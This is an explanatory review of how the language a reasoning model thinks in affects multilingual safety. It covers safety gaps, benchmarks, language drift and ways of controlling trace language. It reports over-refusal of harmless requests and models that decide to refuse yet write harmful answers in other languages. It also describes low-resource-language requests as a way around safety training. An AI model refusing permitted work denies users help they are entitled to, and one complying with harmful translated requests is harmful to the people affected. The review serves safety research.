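# Reasoning Language and Safety in Multilingual Reasoning Models

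## What is a model's reasoning language, and why might it affect safety?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In the trace, the model interprets the user's request, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. Every word of the answer then depends on both the request and the trace. The trace matters for safety because the model can use it to identify a harmful request before writing any of the answer.

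The prompt language, reasoning language and answer language can differ. For example, a model might receive a question in Swahili, reason in English and answer in Swahili. Researchers call this pattern English reasoning. If the trace were also in Swahili, it would be target-language reasoning. English reasoning is common. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) mostly reason in English or Chinese but still answer in the user's language.

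Two languages and three slots make eight combinations, of which four do most of the work in experiments.

| Request | Trace | Answer | Role in an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | Baseline |
| Swahili | English | Swahili | English reasoning |
| Swahili | Swahili | Swahili | Target-language reasoning |
| Swahili | English | English | English reasoning with no return to Swahili |

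To isolate the effect of the reasoning language, an experimenter has to keep the request and the answer language fixed and change only the language of the trace. Tam and colleagues did this by steering the same models to reason in either English or the user's language on the same non-English requests. Comparing the all-English baseline with English reasoning on a Swahili request is less informative because the request and the answer both change language, and either change could cause a difference.

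### Why models refuse more reliably in English

A language model learns many languages during pretraining, when it is trained on an enormous body of text. Developers later give it safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) traced models' weaker safety in other languages to the fact that safety training has concentrated on English, while pretraining covers many languages. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in Swahili but have had very little practice at refusing requests in that language.

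English dominates pretraining as well. According to figures collected in *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), English made up about 93% of the training text of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% of that of Meta's LLaMA-2. Chinese made up 0.13% of LLaMA-2's. Researchers sort languages into high-resource and low-resource by how much text is available. Deng and colleagues used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They classed languages above 1% as high-resource, those below 0.1% as low-resource, and those in between as medium. The labels don't reflect how many people speak a language, so Bengali counts as low-resource despite having some 285 million native speakers.

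Safety research also concentrates on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. For 2024, it counted 118 safety papers on English alone and 35 that covered any other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. The paper also examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing.

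Translating the English safety data could help, but it is hard to do well. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that machine translation into low-resource languages produces odd phrasing and errors, and that the usual training methods, which teach a model to prefer a safe response over an unsafe one, are sensitive to such noise.

As a result, a model that refuses a harmful request in English is more likely to comply when the same request arrives in another language. This is called the multilingual safety gap. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. The gap has persisted across several generations of models. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in September 2026 on two recent reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B-it. The table compares these results with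 older ones on the same collection of harmful requests, MultiJail.

| Model | Measured by | ASR, English | ASR, Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Deng and colleagues, 2023 | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 | Deng and colleagues, 2023 | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 14.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 2.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 11.8% | 15.9% |
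| Gemma4-12B-it | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 4.8% | 11.1% |

Research groups define a successful attack differently, so the results can be used to compare languages within a row but not to rank the models.

The gap also varies by language, and models can be safer in some languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 62.9% for Qwen3-8B in Swahili, but 9.2% in Chinese and 6.7% in Vietnamese, both lower than in English. Averages over languages hide this variation, and which of two models is safer can depend on the user's language. When Yong and colleagues re-examined the 2023 results of Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT had a higher average safety score than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

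### The idea of thinking in English

A model that learned to refuse harmful requests mainly in English still has that knowledge when it receives a request in Swahili, but it can have difficulty using it. Reasoning in English might help, because the model would restate the request in English, where it resembles requests that safety training covered, and decide to refuse before it starts answering in Swahili.

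The idea predates reasoning models and began with tests on school arithmetic. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples and then a maths problem, with the working either in the problem's language or in English. Across eleven languages, Google's PaLM-540B solved 48.1% of the problems with working in the problem's language and 51.3% with working in English. The gain was larger for Swahili, from 35.2% to 44.4%. English working did not help in every language, and on Thai problems it scored 49.6%, compared with 52.8% for Thai working. Translating the problems into English with Google Translate first gave the best average, 55.0%.

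Prompts based on this idea appeared in 2023. *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a template that told the model to retell the request in English and then solve it step by step. On the same arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 70.0% with this template and 45.5% when told only to work step by step. The older text-davinci-003 did not benefit (23.9% against 25.7%), so the effect depended on the model. That summer, *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) tested having models translate the input into English themselves. This beat answering directly across five tasks, which is decent evidence that models have abilities they fail to use when the prompt is in another language.

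Wang and colleagues extended the idea from accuracy to safety in October 2023 by adding one instruction: "Please think in English and then generate the response in the original language." They reasoned that English safety training could then take effect before the answer began. They tested the instruction on ChatGPT in four languages, using risky prompts about insults, crime, and ethics. On average, the share of unsafe answers fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. Russian improved most, from 13.0% to 2.7%, while Japanese improved only slightly, from 23.7% to 20.3%.

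The result is suggestive, but it comes from a model that is now long out of date. ChatGPT had no separate reasoning phase at the time, so nobody could check whether it was thinking in English. The experiment also counted only unsafe answers, so a model that had become more reluctant to answer anything would have shown the same improvement.

### What could go wrong

When a model reasons in English about a Swahili request, it has to translate the request, whether or not it writes the translation out, and translation can lose meaning. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur for people of Asian descent whom the speaker accuses of having adopted Western values. A model that takes the word to mean the fruit will miss the harm. Translation can also make harmless text look harmful. Yong and colleagues cite a Chinese word that is literally obscene but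 can also express admiration, so a literal English translation would make a compliment look like abuse. The risk of such errors should be greatest in the languages the model understands least, which tend to be the ones with the widest safety gap.

A model may also fail to act on a correct judgement when it switches back to the user's language. For example, it may conclude in English that it should refuse, then write a harmful answer in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues found cases of this in both models they tested.

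The reasoning language also affects who can read the trace. A user who reads Swahili but no English cannot check an English trace for misunderstandings or see why the model refused a request. A safety team that works in English, however, needs traces in English.

Much of the disagreement is about why a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Swahili. The model may not detect the harm, in which case moving its reasoning into English should help considerably. Alternatively, it may detect the harm but fail to act on it when writing in Swahili, and then a better reasoning trace will change little.

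### Measuring refusals

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as a success. Deng and colleagues sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), and reported only the unsafe share. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks. Under their rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an ASR of 98% on a set of 100 harmful requests in Swahili. They note that this model often produces irrelevant text in Swahili, so the 98% probably includes some answers that contain no dangerous advice.

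A worse defect is that ASR doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *XSTest* that a model that refuses every prompt would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and it was a problem in 2023. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its default instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in their test, including a question about where to buy a can of coke.

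Refusal accuracy takes in both kinds of error. In its simplest form it is the share of all requests, harmful and harmless, that the model handles correctly:

refusal accuracy = (harmful requests refused + harmless requests answered) / all requests

Here are three invented models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For simplicity, each model gives a harmful answer to every harmful request it does not refuse.

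| Invented model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | ASR | Over-refusal | Refusal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Judges each request | 90 | 95 | 10% | 5% | 92.5% |

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect attack success rate (ASR). Refusal accuracy scores it the same as a model that answers every request, but only if the test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, refusing everything would score 90%. Refusal accuracy is therefore safest to read alongside the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

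Something close to the invented case happened when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for safety in two ways. In one version they adjusted a set of internal units selected for the purpose, and in the other they adjusted the same number of random units. Average ASR on MultiJail fell from 15.5% to 1.6% with the selected units and to 1.9% with the random ones. But refusals of safe requests rose from 4.4% before training to 6.4% with the selected units and 52% with the random ones.

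Models can also differ in which of the two errors they make. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all eleven languages tested. A single score for "multilingual safety" would not show which error a model makes.

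Four benchmarks recur in this research:

- **MultiJail** consists of 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages, from Chinese to Swahili and Javanese.
- **AdvBench-X** takes about 500 harmful instructions from an English collection called AdvBench and renders them in languages with different amounts of available text.
- **XSTest** pairs 250 safe English prompts that look dangerous on the surface with 200 that really are unsafe, and so measures over-refusal.
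- **MGSM**, the arithmetic test that Shi and colleagues built, has 250 grade-school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages, and it measures accuracy.

XSTest is in English, so measuring over-refusal with it in Swahili or Thai requires translation, and translation errors can go unnoticed. Al Sahili and colleagues used a language model to translate XSTest and six other collections into eleven languages, and their automatic checks found that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English. The harmful requests in MultiJail and AdvBench-X were also first written in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) observes that benchmarks of this kind inherit the harms of their English source. They are therefore unlikely to include, in any language, a request that is dangerous only because of a local law or institution.

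## Which language do reasoning models think in by default?

Open-weight reasoning models usually think in English by default, though some languages and models are exceptions. In 2025, Tam and colleagues ran four such models in eight languages and automatically detected the language of the traces and answers. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases.

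Swahili and Telugu requests consistently led to English traces. In Tam and colleagues' summary, Japanese and Korean requests led to traces in either the request's language or Chinese, but their detailed counts are less clear-cut. They recorded the first few words of each trace on translated problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and listed the most common opening for each model and request language. The table gives the language of each opening and the number of traces that began with those words.

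| Request | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | English (474) | English (494) | English (253) | English (173) |
| Telugu | English (499) | English (499) | not listed | not listed |
| Spanish | English (489) | English (490) | English (248) | English (209) |
| Japanese | English (208) | English (491) | Chinese (196) | Chinese (204) |
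| Korean | Korean (220) | English (491) | Chinese (107) | Chinese (204) |
| Russian | Russian (365) | Russian (490) | Russian (130) | Russian (278) |
| Chinese | Chinese (479) | Chinese (487) | Chinese (305) | Chinese (181) |

Only the two R1-Distill models moved to Chinese. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on traces from its large model, DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-30B-A3B began its reasoning in English for Japanese and Korean requests too. All four models mostly began in the language of the request when it was Russian or Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with a mismatch of over 90%, unless the other languages account for nearly all of the mismatch or the traces switched language later.

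Bajpai (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that two R1-Distill models frequently switched to English mid-reasoning, even when the prompt was entirely in another language. The opening words of a trace are therefore only a rough guide to the language of the rest.

### What English reasoning looks like

In the simplest case, the model restates the request in English and works from the restatement. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, give an example in which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking receives an Arabic word problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. In its trace, the model first retells the story and then does the subtraction and multiplication, all in English, before answering in Arabic.

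Models also quote parts of the original question in their reasoning. Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "quote-and-think" in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*. They studied it in the s1 models, which are Qwen2.5-Instruct models trained further on 1,000 English reasoning traces. One Japanese problem asks how many rolls of fibre a robe needs if it takes two rolls of blue fibre and half that amount of white. The model copies the Japanese phrase about the white fibre, roughly translates it into English, and works out what the Japanese word for "that" refers to. It decides that the word refers to the blue fibre, so the robe needs one roll of white and three rolls in total. It then considers how a different Japanese wording would have changed the total.

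These models don't often mix languages, and quoting is the most common way they do. In tests on Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese maths problems, at least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces were purely English. When a sentence mixed languages without quotation marks, the non-English words came from the question in at least 70% of cases. The traces for Russian problems were slightly different, with more whole sentences of Russian in the middle of the English reasoning.

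The habit of quoting the prompt matters for safety because it keeps the original wording in the trace, where the model can reinterpret it. If a model only translates "banana" as a fruit, its trace contains no sign that the word can be a slur, whereas a model that quotes the sentence could still identify that meaning. This is an optimistic reading of evidence from arithmetic, where the ambiguities concern quantities rather than insults.

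### Traces that mix languages

Some traces are neither English nor in the user's language but a mixture. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured this across 15 languages by detecting the language of each line of a trace. They then computed the entropy of the resulting proportions:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of lines in language i. Entropy is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread over more languages. With natural logarithms, an even split between two languages gives 0.69.

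The models mostly reasoned in the language of the request when it was English or Chinese. They mixed languages more on Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese requests, often adding English or Chinese. On Arabic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reasoned in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese, though some of the Persian may be a detection error, since Arabic and Persian share a script. As in Tam and colleagues' results, the final answers kept to the user's language much more consistently than the reasoning did.

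A low entropy score shows that the traces are uniform in language, but it does not measure drift. A model that reasoned about every Arabic request entirely in English would have zero entropy, the same as one that reasoned entirely in Arabic. Only the proportions of each language show which one the traces are in.

### Why models drift into English

The best-supported cause is the data from which models learn to reason. The s1 models come close to a controlled experiment on this. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Instruct answered maths questions in the language of the question, even when the prompt included eight worked examples in English. After training on just 1,000 English traces, it reasoned and answered mostly in English, though the quoting shows that it kept most of its multilingual ability.

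DeepSeek's distilled models show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the models they were built from, and average entropy was higher after distillation in all three. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues suspect that the distillation data were mostly English and Chinese, which would also explain why these models switch to Chinese for Japanese and Korean requests. This remains a guess because DeepSeek's paper doesn't break down the data by language.

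In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) measured how often each model already reasoned in the language of the prompt before they trained it. The Qwen3 base models, which have had only pretraining, did so regularly. On Chinese prompts, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 51.1% of its traces in Chinese and 24.0% in English. Most of the finished Qwen3 models used the prompt's language in at least 2.5% of traces only when the prompt was in Chinese, although Qwen3-8B also reached that level in German and Russian. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a finished one, had therefore removed most of this behavior. Post-training usually combines example traces with reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

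Reinforcement learning could cause drift by itself. In the usual set-up for maths, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the language of the trace. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a Korean problem in Korean and four in English, and one of the Korean attempts and three of the English ones are correct. Average success is 50%, so a method that compares each attempt with the group average gives +0.5 to each correct attempt and −0.5 to each wrong one. The English attempts total +1 and the Korean ones −1, so the update pushes the model towards English.

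In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems in Ukrainian and rewarded correct answers. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's output fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and accuracy rose by 17 points. Most of the drop happened between training steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also jumped.

But the effect is far from universal. The same Llama model kept 94% Chinese words after training on Chinese problems and 84% Thai words after training on Thai ones. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept its Ukrainian (99%) but lost its Thai (8%), roughly the reverse of Llama. Dobler and colleagues even found runs that shifted away from the rewarded language. When they gave Qwen3-4B-Base a bonus for reasoning in English on Chinese problems, the share of its traces in Chinese rose from 51.1% to 90.2%. Reinforcement learning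 can apparently also amplify whichever language is already common in a model's attempts. Developers can reward a model for staying in one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that the makers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 did so to suppress language mixing.

The third proposed cause lies inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer produces words. The logit lens technique applies that word-producing step to earlier layers to see which words the model is closest to at that point. Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama-2 with tasks such as translating the French word for "flower" into Chinese, and found that the middle layers were close to English words. They suggest that the model works with concepts that are closer to English words than to those of other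 languages, rather than literally translating into English and starting again.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) found a similar lean toward English in newer models, though the size of the lean varied widely. Gemma-2-27b passed through English the most, while Aya-23-35B, whose training was more multilingual, did so less.

Wang and colleagues linked these hidden layers to the written trace. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated its hidden layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the trace. The correlations for Hindi were around 0.9 in all three models they examined. However, they cover only seven difficulty levels, and the quantities move steadily in one direction, so many explanations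 would predict high correlations.

An internal bias towards English also does not by itself produce English traces. Llama-2 had this bias long before models wrote reasoning traces, and Qwen2.5-Instruct wrote out its reasoning in the user's language until someone trained it on English reasoning. The bias probably makes it easier for a model to reason in English, while post-training determines whether it does.

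### Harder problems cause more drift

Shafique and Marchisio published the most direct test of the effect of problem difficulty in August 2026. They used PolyMath, a maths benchmark with four levels ranging from school to olympiad and research problems, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. They tested three ordinary language models and five reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in two sizes (1.5B and 7B), OLMo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. They instructed the models to think and answer in the language of each problem, so the main results measure how well the models follow this instruction, not which language they would use without it.

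For each level they measured the share of traces and the share of answers in the requested language. Four patterns emerged:

- **Consistent throughout.** Phi-4-mini-reasoning stayed in English on English problems at every level.
- **Inconsistent throughout.** Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems, even the easiest.
- **Gradual decline.** R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 97.1% of its traces in Russian on the easiest Russian problems and 86.7% on the hardest.
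- **Sudden collapse.** The same model wrote 97.9% of its traces in Bengali at the lowest level and 1.6% at the next. Its Bengali answers fell from 98.1% to 0.5%.

Shafique and Marchisio define a collapse as a drop of at least 30 percentage points from one level to the next. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B collapsed in five of the eight languages, in both its traces and its answers. It sometimes solved more of the harder problems after the collapse, with the largest gain in Swahili, presumably because it had stopped reasoning in a language it handled badly. The ordinary language models had no collapse in the language of their answers. Nor did Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but its traces were not in the requested language to begin with, so the lack of a collapse is weak evidence that they were consistent.

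The amount of online text in a language does not predict these results well. Averaged over the four levels, OLMo-3-7B-Think reasoned in Russian on 99.4% of Russian problems, but in Chinese on only 11.3% of Chinese problems and in French on 0.4% of French ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking also kept reasoning in Russian, which matches Tam and colleagues' counts of opening words for its sibling model. Nobody has explained why these models keep reasoning in Russian.

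PolyMath's levels differ in wording as well as difficulty. The easiest problems are everyday stories, while harder maths tends to contain more notation and less ordinary prose to keep a model in the user's language. Two other experiments suggest that difficulty itself also matters. Wang and colleagues used logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth, and made them harder only by increasing the number of characters from two to eight. Entropy mostly rose with the number of characters in all the languages they tested.

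Park and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote 94% of its words in Korean after training on grade-school problems in Korean, but only 14.5% when they added harder problems. Both figures come from the same grade-school test, so training on harder problems also changed how the model reasoned about easy ones.

Mixing also depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues found more of it in science, technology and maths than in the humanities and social sciences, and the difference did not seem to come from the technical questions being harder. Part of the gap may be a measurement artefact, since lines that are mostly symbols are hard to assign to any language. If the pattern is real, results from maths could overstate how much models mix languages when considering harmful requests written in ordinary prose.

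### Free choice of language does not secure the answer

Shafique and Marchisio tested whether models return to the user's language more reliably when they can think in any language. They dropped the instruction about the language of the trace and kept the one about the answer. On the hardest problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the requested language in six of the eight languages, the same number as with both instructions. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the number rose from six to seven.

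They ran this test only on those two small models, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking often reasoned in English or Chinese about problems in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu, despite its instructions, but at least 90% of its answers in each of the eight languages were in the requested language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) notes that models told to reason in a given language may still use another, so its experiments also insert a short phrase at the start of the trace.

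### Closed models

Almost all of these measurements come from open-weight models, because closed systems hide their raw traces, as *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) points out. Outside researchers can't repeat Tam and colleagues' count on a model such as GPT-6 Astra, and they can't infer the language of its trace from the language of its answer.

The evidence on closed models is older and indirect. Wang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model from early 2025, and found that it mixed languages more than any open model in their comparison of technical subjects. Its entropy on college maths was 0.84, compared with at most 0.40 for the open models. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the internal circuits of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which does not write a separate reasoning trace. The study found both shared and language-specific circuits, with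 English often dominating when languages competed.

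## How can developers set the reasoning language?

Developers can ask for a language in the prompt, write the first words of the trace themselves, train the model on example traces in that language, or reward the model for using it during reinforcement learning. The first two methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, so a researcher can switch languages from one request to the next. The other two need training data and computing power, but the model can then keep to the language without either of the first two methods.

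### Asking in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt which language to think in. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested this on six open-weight models in eleven languages. They used grade-school maths problems from MGSM, problems from AIME (an American maths contest for high-school students) and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

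Larger models mostly followed the instruction on easy problems. The 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reasoned in the requested language 94.0% of the time on MGSM, but only 46.3% of the time on AIME and 42.3% on GPQA.

Results also varied by language. On French AIME problems with an instruction to think in French, the same model reasoned in French 3.3% of the time and in English the rest. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had the same difficulty with French. On Japanese problems, an instruction to think in Japanese produced Japanese traces 8.8% of the time and Chinese traces 80.2% of the time. Instructions to think in Russian and German succeeded on 99.8% and 96.4% of problems in the same language. For no obvious reason, an instruction to think in German succeeded on 84.5% of Chinese problems but only 16.4% of French ones.

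More elaborate prompts can work better. *LANG* (2026) reports that a prompting method called QRT raised the language consistency of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 23.3% to 85.1% on a multilingual maths benchmark, but lowered accuracy by 11.3%.

### Writing the first words of the trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so a trace that begins in Japanese will most likely continue in Japanese. Developers can use this by adding a prefill, a few words in the language they want, right after the marker that opens the trace. The model then continues from those words.

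For each language, Tam and colleagues chose the seed word that most often opened the models' own traces in that language, using the counts described earlier. The seed words were "Okay" for English, "Хорошо" (roughly "okay") for Russian, "嗯" ("hmm") for Chinese in most models, and words meaning "first" for Spanish and Japanese.

The procedure works less well when a model almost never reasons in the language. Only three of QwQ-32B's traces on the Spanish problems began with the chosen Spanish word, and only two on the Swahili problems began with the chosen Swahili phrase, which breaks off mid-word. QwQ-32B had no Telugu opening, so Tam and colleagues used one from another model. The prefills still worked in a later test on toxic prompts, where QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B kept to the prefilled language in over 97% of cases.

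Qi and colleagues instead used a full sentence, a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the name of the language. The table shows how often each model then reasoned in the requested language, averaged over the eleven languages.

| Model | AIME, instruction | AIME, prefill | MGSM, instruction | MGSM, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 49.0% | 86.6% | 54.0% | 86.1% |
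| R1-Distill 7B | 48.5% | 90.7% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 40.9% | 95.9% | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 46.3% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6% | 84.1% | 72.8% | 92.1% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9% | 95.8% | 83.1% | 98.6% |

The prefill helped every model but usually lowered accuracy, and the smallest models still drifted from the requested language in more than a tenth of cases on AIME. Researchers now often combine a prefill with an instruction. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) adds a prefilled Swahili sentence to its Swahili instruction because models may ignore the instruction alone. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same combination to make a model reason in German, English or French while always answering in German.

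A prefill can also change how often a model checks its work. Tam and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B English maths problems with prefills in eight languages, and used another language model to count the checking steps in each trace. The average was 7.3 with the English prefill, 8.5 with the Chinese one, 3.6 with the Japanese one and 0.3 with the Spanish one. Spanish is a high-resource language, so the model's unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the low figure. The seed words may be part of the reason. "Okay" and "hmm" sound like someone starting to think aloud, whereas "first" could equally open a textbook solution with no checking. If so, some of the effects that experiments attribute to the reasoning language come from the opening words.

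Tam and colleagues recognized that prefills could bias the reasoning, so they compared them with token masking. Masking blocks every token outside the target language while the model writes, but doesn't dictate the opening words. They tested it on R1-Distill-Llama-8B in two languages, and the table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Problem language | Target language of the trace | Prefill | Masking |
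|---|---|---|---|
| English | Japanese | 64.8% | 61.4% |
| English | Chinese | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 32.6% | 42.0% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 73.6% | 73.6% |

They report no significant difference between the methods. That seems right for Chinese, but on Japanese problems accuracy was 9.4 points higher with masking. With 500 problems, this is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Masking also produced fewer Japanese traces on those problems (63.6% against 75.0%), which may explain its higher accuracy. The check did not cover Swahili or Telugu, where prefills have the least natural material to draw on.

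Tam and colleagues kept the prefill because masking has its own drawbacks. They found only 1,410 Japanese tokens in this model's vocabulary, compared with 4,225 Chinese tokens, and having so few may limit what the model can express. Languages also share tokens, so it is often unclear which ones to block.

To use a prefill, developers must be able to write the start of the reasoning trace. They can do this when they run an open-weight model, but generally not when they use a closed model that hides its trace. A prefill also sets only the opening of the trace, so the model can still switch languages later.

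### Fine-tuning on translated traces

In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust a model's parameters to make it more likely to write traces like the examples they provide. Few long traces exist in languages other than English and Chinese, so developers usually translate English ones. They can use the same approach for safety training.

Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 100 or 250 maths solutions per language in Japanese, Thai and Telugu. Even 100 examples per language made the model reason in the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

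Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, used the method on a much larger scale. Their starting point was Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters from the company Cohere. They combined three kinds of training data:

- **English reasoning.** Well over a million English problems with traces, which teach the model to solve problems.
- **Translated reasoning.** English traces machine-translated into 44 languages, with at most about 5,000 examples for most of them.
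- **Ordinary multilingual instructions.** About 4.9 million examples in 67 languages with an empty reasoning trace, which are much cheaper to obtain.

Mofakhami and colleagues kept the translated part small because long traces are hard to translate. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, translation systems are rarely trained on such text, and one small mistake can break the logic of everything after it. Translating into low-resource languages takes even more computation, because models split their words into more tokens. They also removed English examples that would translate badly, such as requests for an exact number of words and traces that discuss translation.

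The resulting model reasoned in the language of the prompt over 93% of the time across 60 languages and six benchmarks. At least 15 of those languages had no translated traces in the training data, so the behaviour transferred beyond the languages that did. Adding more languages and including ordinary instructions both helped this transfer, while the English traces remained necessary for difficult maths. Mixing the three kinds of data in each training batch balanced accuracy and language control better than training on them one after another.

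These results make fine-tuning look much more practical than prompting for low-resource languages, where Mofakhami and colleagues say prompting works worst. But training has not made prompting redundant. In their main comparison with other models, they put a phrase asking for in-language reasoning before each request, and even the strongest models, including Cohere's Command A+ and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sometimes reasoned in another language.

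### Rewarding the language

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead of example traces. DeepSeek trained R1 using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), as did several later projects on reasoning language. GRPO compares the model's attempts at the same problem, as in the earlier example of the Korean problem. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the others. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, with limits on each update so that the model doesn't change too fast.

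The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. If every attempt gets the same reward, each rᵢ equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero and the model learns nothing from these rewards. This happens when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, or so easy that every attempt succeeds. (The standard deviation is also zero in this case, so software typically adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

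An early version of the model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a trace. To prevent this in R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

Reward_language = (target-language words in the trace) / (all words in the trace)

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. A hypothetical group of four attempts at a Japanese problem illustrates how much difference that can make. Each attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for a trace entirely in Japanese.

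| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Language reward | Advantage, accuracy only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trace, correct | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| English trace, correct | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Japanese trace, correct | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Japanese trace, wrong | 0 | 1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

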